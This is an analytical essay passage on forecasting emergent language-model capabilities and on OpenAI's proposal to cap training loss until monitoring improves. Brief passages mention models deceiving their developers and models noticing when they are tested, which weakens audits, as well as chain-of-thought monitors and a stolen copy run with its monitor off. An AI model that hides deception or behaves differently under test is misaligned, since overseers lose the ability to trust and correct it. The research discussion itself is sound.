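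Suppose, for example, that models learn a skill in 20 per cent of training runs at one size and 80 per cent at the next size up. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks exactly like an emergent capability. The chance that both succeed is 16 per cent, as is the chance that both fail, and there is a 4 per cent chance that only the smaller model succeeds. Whether the graph shows a jump therefore depends partly on luck, but when it does, the two models really do differ in whether they have the skill.

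The clusters weren't created by a harsh metric, because Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. For a test closer to a real language model, they took the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, one cluster of runs scored near zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent, which is the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored at about that level or higher. The smaller model's clusters also remained under a continuous metric, but its general training loss formed a single smooth group, so a developer who watched only that loss would probably have missed the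 split.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the low-scoring Qwen runs had failed to learn a very basic skill, answering in the multiple-choice format. We don't yet know whether the largest models vary as much between runs. If they do, a developer who tests one smaller model finds out only what that run happened to learn, and a second run at the same size might have learned something else.

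In their survey, Berti and colleagues treat the clusters and the internal reorganisation of networks as evidence that some discontinuities are real, but they describe the flat line that Wu and Lo decomposed as a statistical illusion. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports signs of such reorganisation in small models, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point.

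The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, a split into easy and hard questions, a change of prompt, and an examination of the mechanism inside the model. The jump on MMLU, probably the best-studied case, survives the change of metric but arguably not the split into easy and hard questions. The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. GPT-3's written answers improved smoothly under one metric, but scores on multiple-choice problems rose sharply under another. Most likely, metrics exaggerated many of the published jumps and a smaller number are real.

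Something new could appear even if the performance curve were perfectly smooth. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its parts don't. He notes that nobody has established that such a property must arrive suddenly or unpredictably.

### When only complete success counts

According to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer thinks his work means people can perhaps stop worrying that larger models will bring unpredictable emergent capabilities. His conclusion assumes that harm increases smoothly when a model's underlying performance does, but often harm doesn't.

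Exact matching is a harsh way to grade arithmetic, since it gives no credit for 680 when the answer is 681, but it is the right way to grade many attacks. An intruder who gets past nine of a computer network's ten defenses may gain nothing, and a laboratory procedure may produce nothing useful if one step goes wrong. If a model's chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack gradually rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the whole attack goes from working about one time in nine to three times in five. The gradual progress on each step does not make the successful attacks less harmful.

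Retries can make the change more abrupt. Suppose a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, then learns to notice a failed step and try it once more. Its success rate per step rises to 96 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11 to 66 per cent. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 62 per cent chance of working at least once. The risk is serious if attempts are cheap and nobody notices the failures, but much lower if every attempt uses up rare materials.

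A measure that improves smoothly can still warn planners before an apparent jump in capability, provided they know which measure to use and track it in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues found theirs by rescoring answers that models had already produced, on tasks with known correct answers. A planner worried about an attack has to think of the attack first, then break it into steps and test each one. Edit distance won't always help, because a program one character away from working may not run at all.

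The average accuracy across steps can also mislead. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps right 99 per cent of the time but the tenth only 1 per cent of the time. Its average is 89 per cent, but its chance of completing the task is just under 1 per cent. If the next model gets the tenth step right 90 per cent of the time, the average rises only to 98 per cent, while the chance of completing the task rises to 82 per cent. Tracking the weakest step is more informative, but if a model learns that step abruptly, as some of Zhao's models learned addition, there may be no smooth quantity to measure.

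Small errors in forecasting accuracy on each step also become large errors in forecasting success on the whole task. If a planner expects the next model to get each of ten steps right between 85 and 95 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Testing the whole task directly avoids this problem, but rare behaviour, such as a success rate of one in 1,024, takes thousands of attempts to detect reliably. Running that many attempts is easy for simple arithmetic but close to impossible when each one is a week-long intrusion into a realistic network.

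## How well can a model's capabilities be forecast from smaller models?

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described how the company forecast the model's coding scores by extrapolating from much smaller models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, put the difference in training compute between those models and GPT-4 at a thousandfold. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, put it at more than ten thousandfold. Either would be a very long range for a forecast, but OpenAI didn't disclose its full method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

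The forecast was also easier to make because, as Snell and colleagues point out, the smaller models could already do some of the task. Forecasting how far a rising score will go is much easier than forecasting when a score will start to rise. Researchers outside OpenAI have since published several forecasting methods of their own, with enough data to show how far ahead each one works.

### From compute to loss to test score

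Early attempts went straight from a model's size or training compute to its test score. The relationship was often noisy, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Many researchers now work in two stages. They use a scaling law to forecast the next model's loss, then convert that loss into a score with a second formula, such as

score = *f* + *g* × e^(−*h* × loss)

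where they estimate *f*, *g* and *h* from models they already have. Loss is a useful go-between because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores.

Suppose the existing models fit *f* = 0, *g* = 5 and *h* = 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 scores 25 per cent, and one with a loss of 2.5 scores 41 per cent. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.23 for the next model, the forecast is 54 per cent. An error of 0.05 in the loss would only change the forecast to 51 or 57 per cent, which most planners could accept. The bigger danger is that the second formula stops working, or never worked for this test.

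Lourie and colleagues checked how often the formula works, using 46 tests from an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes. Scores followed the formula closely on 18 of the tests, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, larger models did worse, or scores changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues left out another test because the software that ran it had the wrong answers in its key.

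Even the choice of held-out text can change which models seem to learn a task sooner. Models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to learn to answer questions about conversations sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one study's models and tests, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. The study also counts S-shaped curves as irregular, though other methods can forecast some of them. Some tests may have shown no trend because every model was too small to do them. But a planner with a new test doesn't know in advance whether results on it will be predictable.

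### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of the best-known tests are multiple-choice, which creates a separate problem for forecasting. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces step by step how these scores are calculated, using five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

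Scoring a model on a multiple-choice question starts with the probability it gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a set of difficult science questions, this probability rose reliably with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. The next step discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, after which only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship with compute further.

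Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give to every wrong option, as well as to the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. It picks the correct option and answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.4 but one of the wrong ones 0.5, so it answers incorrectly, although it has improved on the measure that scaling laws track.

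Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because a model gets a question wrong if it gives any single wrong option a higher probability than the right one. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's 2023 paper used to smooth out jumps, doesn't solve it either, since it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question. They don't know whether this would work, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude among questions where the correct answer had the same probability.

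This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. Someone writing a test for a dangerous capability could avoid the problem by asking for a working program or a written answer.

### Measuring very small chances of success

A small model that scores zero on a coding test may still solve a problem once in ten thousand attempts. Hu and colleagues developed a method called PassUntil to detect this. They had a model attempt the same problem until it succeeded or had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first success came on attempt 2,000, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 2,000.

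They then assumed that the success rate follows

success rate = e^(−*c* × *N*^(−*α*))

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are positive constants that depend on the task. This is the same kind of formula that Schaeffer's 2023 paper used to explain apparent jumps. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in size halves the exponent. The next three models would succeed about 0.3, 6 and 24 per cent of the time. An ordinary test of 100 problems would probably miss the first two models' successes, but PassUntil can pick up the trend from them.

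Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and other text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average success rate. For the other, they fitted a curve to each problem, and used the loss on the correct answers to help with problems that the small models hardly ever solved.

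| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 per cent, from the first row, is the lowest of the four results. The error on the emoji task was 19 per cent, which is still small for an ability that most tests would miss entirely. However, the forecasts covered a short range. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times larger than the largest model used to make the forecast, and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

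Some abilities also improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to learn an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving gaps in the curve. The researchers could fit a more complicated formula to the accelerating curves afterwards, but did not forecast them.

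One tentative explanation for why larger models sometimes exceed forecasts based on smaller ones is that a network can contain several mechanisms for the same task. A crude mechanism that improves slowly may produce all of a small model's successes, while a better one is still too weak to contribute. Once the better mechanism overtakes the crude one, the success rate rises much faster than the early trend implied. If this is right, even precise measurements of small models aren't enough for forecasting, because they track the crude mechanism rather than the one that drives later success.

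PassUntil also needs a task where random guessing almost never succeeds and a computer can check the answers. Programming fits well, and finding flaws in software might too. Laboratory procedures don't, because attempting one 100,000 times is impractical.

### Comparing models from many developers

A single family of models usually gives a forecaster only three to five points to draw a curve through. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got more points by using models that others had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

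A model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the rest, so a few numbers can summarise its scores. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first combination captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. Ruan and colleagues interpret these three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

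Each model then has three coordinates. Within a family, these rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. To forecast performance on another task, Ruan and colleagues took a weighted sum of the three coordinates, plus a constant, as *x*, and fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

As *x* rises steadily from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score rises from 2 to 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent, so steady progress in the coordinates produces an S-shaped curve in the score.

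The researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks came from Wei's list of emergent abilities. The forecasts were accurate for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and much better than forecasts based on training compute alone. For subtraction and multiplication, the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because so many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial.

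Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before many of the models they later tested were released. By September they had tried the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts held up. This is more convincing than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

But the method calculates a new model's coordinates from that model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks, then uses them to forecast its scores on harder tests. It therefore can't be applied directly to a model that nobody has trained. A developer planning next year's model would first have to forecast the coordinates from compute, which adds another source of error.

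The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, where a model has to take actions over many rounds. This is encouraging because agent tasks are closer to the harms people worry about, but each test checked the forecast against only one or two stronger models.

### Fine-tuning small models to see what is coming

If every existing model does no better than chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues produced one by fine-tuning weak models on the task. Scores then began to rise in less capable models than when they only put solved examples in the prompt, and using more fine-tuning examples made the rise begin in even weaker models. By extrapolating this pattern back to almost no fine-tuning examples, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task from a prompt alone.

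They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, from various points in its training. All of them were at or near chance on four tests when prompted normally. The team fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data, sometimes just a few hundred examples, and fitted the loss at which scores began to rise as

threshold loss = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other three letters are constants. Setting *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast, which the team compared with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

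All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. Snell and colleagues then repeated the forecast without the most capable copies to find out how early the method would have worked. The last column below converts their results into time, assuming training compute keeps growing tenfold every 1.2 years, the rate in the Epoch AI data that Kearns used.

| Test | Extra compute before the capability appeared | Equivalent warning |
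|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times | 9 months |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9 times | 8.5 months |
| CoLA, spotting ungrammatical sentences | 2.3 times | 5 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 4 months |

A developer who needs six months to build a safeguard would have enough time in the first two cases but not in the others. The conversion is rough and assumes that somebody runs the experiment as soon as it could work. On GSM8K, one forecast from an intermediate point narrowly missed the 0.1 limit, although an earlier one had succeeded.

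The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a small drop in loss can require a much larger model. Snell and colleagues made another forecast for APPS, a difficult coding test on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They expected scores to start rising once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model more than four times larger, with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained a Llama 2 model that large.

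Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and for some dangerous tasks a developer may not have any or may not want to create them. It may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. When it works, it can reveal a present risk as well as help predict when later models will have a capability. If a developer can teach a weak model to do something dangerous with a few hundred examples, anyone with the model's weights and similar examples can already teach it the same thing.

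### Warning signs within a training run

Zhao's experiments showed that models with identical settings can learn different things depending on their random seed. In a July 2026 preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe tries to use changes inside the network to forecast when each run will acquire an ability.

The ability is copying a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, a model with this ability predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The mechanism behind it is called an induction head. A simpler mechanism, which tracks the previous token, forms first, and Howe used it as the warning sign.

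Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds. Each learned to copy at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. A simpler mechanism crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, about 15 per cent of the run, and the models crossed it in almost the same order as they later learned to copy. The training loss predicted this order just as well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when copying was already emerging.

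To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None set off the alarm. Howe then tested the rule, fixed in advance, on 20 further models that had a different width or were trained on a different artificial language. Nineteen of them learned to copy within the forecast interval.

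Howe then set out to break the rule, and managed it twice:

- In a new artificial language, keeping track of the previous token was useful for other reasons. The alarm went off in all ten models that could never learn to copy. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed these false alarms.
- Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) or the amount of text per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better: across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. A final test on five new runs supported it.

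These tests for false alarms are unusually thorough, and developers could copy the practice of training models that can't acquire an ability. But the experiments used tiny models, one ability and a single graphics card. Howe ran all the blind tests and kept the advance predictions in a personal code repository, so the preprint includes no independent replication. Saved copies of larger public models, with up to about a billion parameters, show the two mechanisms appearing in the same order, but researchers can't use them to test the timing of individual runs because there is only one run for each set of settings.

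If the 84 per cent figure held for a large model that acquired a dangerous ability on day 60 of training, the warning would come on about day 50. Ten days is too short to build most safeguards but long enough to pause the run. Knowing which mechanism to watch is harder, since most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, as Howe acknowledges.

### From test scores to harm

A forecast that a model will score 70 per cent on a biology exam doesn't tell a planner how much it would help somebody make a weapon. Researchers can measure that help, or uplift, by comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as

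uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

so an uplift of 2 means that people did twice as well with the model. These trials can take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores on public benchmarks, using a regression:

estimated uplift = *β*₁ × benchmark 1 + *β*₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights *β* from models that had already been through human trials. The benchmarks might include graduate-level biology exams for biological risks and tests of writing exploits for hacking. Developers could then run new trials only as spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift exceeded some limit.

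This would be useful if it worked, but so far it is only a proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues did not fit a regression, and there is very little data to fit one to. They list nine public evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks, and four don't report an uplift figure. The figures in the other five range from 0.94 to 2.5, for different tasks and scoring systems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to have an uplift of 2.1 in one trial of drafting plans to acquire bioweapons and 1.5 in another. We couldn't learn much from a regression about the difference between two models if repeated trials of the same model differ by that much.

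The formula also breaks down when people can't do a task at all without AI, because the denominator is then zero and the uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a weighted sum of benchmark scores is always finite, so the regression could miss the models that most need a human trial.

### What the forecasts can and can't tell a planner

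These methods are most useful when somebody has already written a test and wants to know when models will pass it. A developer could repeat the fine-tuning experiment on each new model and start building a safeguard once the forecast date is no further away than the time needed to build it. When scores haven't yet started to rise, the evidence supports forecasts for models trained with about two to four times more compute. Longer forecasts are possible once scores are rising, but the developer should check that scores on that test follow a steady trend.

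The methods can also partly predict what people will later get a finished model to do. Ruan and colleagues forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting would improve stronger models' maths scores from weaker models' results. Fine-tuning a model shows what a determined user could get it to do now. Both approaches cover only techniques that already exist. PassUntil can measure a success rate of 1 in 100,000 on a given problem, but forecasting how often a model will misbehave in public use also requires knowing what the public will ask it.

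The methods offer very little direct help with capabilities that nobody has listed, because each starts from a test, a set of examples or a known mechanism. Three numbers capture 97 per cent of the differences between models on the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues chose, but an ability that none of those benchmarks measures could depend on something other than those three numbers.

Testing existing public models shortens the delay between thinking of a capability and forecasting it. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same forecasts from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, so a researcher with a new worry could write a test, run it on a dozen public models and make a first forecast without training anything. The people best placed to suggest such tests often work outside AI companies, in hospitals, banks or power stations, and this method is cheap enough for them to take part.

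An alarm that could detect any new ability, without the ability being specified in advance, would help much more. Howe tested such a signal on small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. The signal didn't require the correct answers, and at first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with fresh runs, it raised false alarms in networks that never learned the rule, and it turned out to have mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to the training.

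## Can one measure of training progress give warning?

Howe was looking for a warning that would work without anyone specifying the ability in advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the loss may already give developers something close to that. He argues this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 with the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

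### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI measured its base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held back from training. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies most on the resulting numbers, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3.

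The table shows the capabilities he associates with each level of loss.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Models made major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began solving open mathematical problems |
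| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2.0 | OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities but doesn't know which |

These small differences add up over a long text. A fall of 0.23, from GPT-3.5's loss to 0.76, makes the correct continuation about ten times as likely over ten tokens and about ten billion times as likely over a hundred. This may partly explain why small improvements in loss matter so much for long programs and proofs.

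### Why both sides can use these figures

This table gives some support to the view that planners can manage with bounds. Each advance in it came at a lower loss than the one before, and a developer with a good scaling law can forecast a model's loss before training it. If the pattern holds, a developer whose next model will only reach a loss of 0.75 doesn't yet need to worry about capabilities that appear at 0.7.

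Someone who thinks unpredictability undermines planning will point to the last row. OpenAI has the models, the data and years of practice, but still can't say what it expects. Pachocki also writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the earlier capabilities would appear at those values. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, made the stronger claim that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

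Yudkowsky's remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who could hardly have made predictions on a scale OpenAI hadn't published. Pachocki's admission is better evidence because his colleagues had the numbers. Outsiders can now try to make predictions by writing down what they expect between 0.68 and 0.7 before any model reaches that range.

The table's values are also less exact than they look. Chain-of-thought prompting already helped the largest LaMDA models before GPT-4 came out, so the entry at 0.91 depends on a judgement about when models became good enough at chain-of-thought reasoning. And if a model with a loss of 0.76 solves problems that its predecessor couldn't, the threshold could lie anywhere between the two models' losses, or the difference could come from better post-training.

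### How steady is the curve?

Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but it need not fall smoothly over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

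This greatly changes estimates of how much time is left. A model at 0.76 has to improve by 0.06 to reach the top of Pachocki's window, which would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. At the new rate, a planner who needed six months to build a safeguard would not have enough time.

Even the slow period was uneven. The fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is larger than three years of decline at the old rate.

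The new rate may not last either. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that Cotra and Denain should have considered a fairly mundane explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and used its spare computing power for a few larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits Pachocki's explanation, as The Free Press Journal reports it, that the acceleration came mainly from long-term investment in research and compute and only partly from automation.

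If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period may predict better than either line. The measure fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would take about a year to fall from 0.76 to the top of the window. The same published figures therefore support estimates of five months, one year and three years.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the more basic worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data is small.

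A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the curve. If one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, a model that uses it and has a loss of 0.90 per token has a total loss of 900 on the file. If another tokenizer splits the file into 900 tokens, a model that uses it and predicts the file equally well has the same total loss, but a loss of 1.00 per token. The second model would look worse by 0.10, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

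OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, there may have been some real progress in the years when the figures were flat. The steep fall in 2026 would be harder to explain this way, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports some of its losses this way.

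### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Vanguard USA quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, partly because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

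Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70. A developer whose scaling law forecasts a loss of 0.72 for its next model could go ahead. One whose scaling law forecasts 0.69 would have to train a smaller model or wait until the industry reached the milestone. Once it did, developers would agree on a lower limit and a new milestone. The main attraction of the idea is that, unlike tests for listed capabilities, it doesn't require anyone to know which capabilities appear at 0.69.

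But stopping at a limit helps only if the milestone is the right one. A better monitor might reveal that a model is deceiving its developer, whatever new ability the model is using, but it might do much less against someone who runs a stolen copy with the monitor switched off.

Pachocki also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

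About a week later, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman restated the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with monitorability as the main criterion at the first threshold. They still favour using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argue that cautious companies need shared standards to avoid losing out to less cautious ones, and cite what OpenAI lost by pausing in September.

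Pachocki's limits are meant to give monitoring time to catch up. Altman and Brockman go further and want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman calls this a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot.

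One of those details is how to compare a model with a person. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, but a loss of 0.7 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how a model compares with people. Somebody would still have to decide how low the loss can go before a model is too smart, presumably using other tests.

### Objections to a limit on loss

A single limit for all developers would need a common scale, which they lack because they use different tokenizers and train on different mixtures of text. A company that trained mostly on code might get a lower loss on OpenAI's test than a rival with a better model overall. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different labs' scores aren't directly comparable.

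thezvi replies that this doesn't matter much at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes within one company's family of models. That is a good reason for every company to publish its figures. It isn't much of a defence of a shared limit, since nobody could tell whether 0.70 at one company was stricter than 0.85 at another. Pachocki thinks developers can find ways to compare base models once they commit to transparency, as Mint reports.

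Outsiders can't check the figures because the test text is private. Publishing it would let anyone rerun the test, but developers could then train on it. An auditor could test every company's base model on a text it keeps secret, but companies would have to give the auditor access to those models, which are some of their most valuable property.

Developers normally want their models to look good, but a limit gives them a reason to make the base model look worse, for example by leaving some code out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage. OpenAI acknowledges that advances in training can blur the line between stages, so a rule would have to define exactly when to measure the loss.

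Post-training is probably the most serious gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 could have let through almost three years of progress. Pachocki would presumably answer that the ability behind reasoning models was already latent in GPT-4, and that post-training brought it out. That may be true, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model about 18 months after GPT-4. A planner watching only the loss would have known that GPT-4 might have hidden abilities, but not what they were or when someone would find them.

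O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss can't show what an agent will do once it has an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service. He would rather have developers test in isolated environments whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely. These tests are much closer to actual harm, but they cover only dangers listed in advance, so they seem better used alongside a limit on loss than in place of it.

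### The unknown floor

No model can get its loss down to zero, because some text is unpredictable. If a file records the results of fair coin tosses, one token per toss, even a perfect predictor can only give each result a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. Code contains arbitrary choices too, such as variable names.

A more complete scaling law therefore includes a floor. Lourie and colleagues use this common form:

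loss = *ε* + *ζ*/*p*^*ι* + *η*/*d*^*κ*

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the other letters from existing models. The floor is *ε*. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data.

How much a given improvement matters depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. If the floor is 0.50, a model at 0.76 is 0.26 above it, and getting to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of that gap. If the floor is 0.65, the gap is only 0.11, and the same step removes 55 per cent of it. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, progress will appear to slow while smaller reductions in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equally spaced limits on loss would allow larger and larger leaps while the published curve appeared to level off.

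The floor may also depend on the predictor's computing power. A pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could work out its output, but to a realistic predictor the output looks like noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) separates this kind of noise from the structure that a predictor with limited computing power can learn. The amount of learnable structure, which the paper calls epiplexity, differed between data sources and tracked performance on downstream tasks. The paper proposes using epiplexity to choose training data, but a similar estimate for OpenAI's test text would make the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 easier to interpret.

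### Do models with the same loss have the same capabilities?

A limit on loss assumes that two models with equal loss can do roughly the same things. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. They assume it in their experiments rather than test it, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that it held across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer, provided the pretraining data stayed the same. Du and colleagues' models of three sizes, all trained on the same text, also fit this pattern.

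The correspondence doesn't require capabilities to be predictable. Lourie also led the earlier study in which only 39 per cent of tests followed a clean trend. Both findings can be true, because two models with a loss of 0.76 could have the same abilities even if nobody could have guessed those abilities from models at 0.80. Pachocki's proposal needs little more than this correspondence. If the correspondence holds, pretraining shouldn't produce surprises while developers stay above a tested loss, but it might once they go below it.

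The condition about data is a problem because OpenAI has almost certainly changed its training data since GPT-3.5, and its competitors use different data. Lourie's earlier comparison of RedPajama and C4 showed that such differences matter. The correspondence is therefore more reliable for successive models from one developer that keeps its data fixed than for models across the industry. It also applies only to base models, so the similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 don't contradict it, but people mostly use models after post-training.

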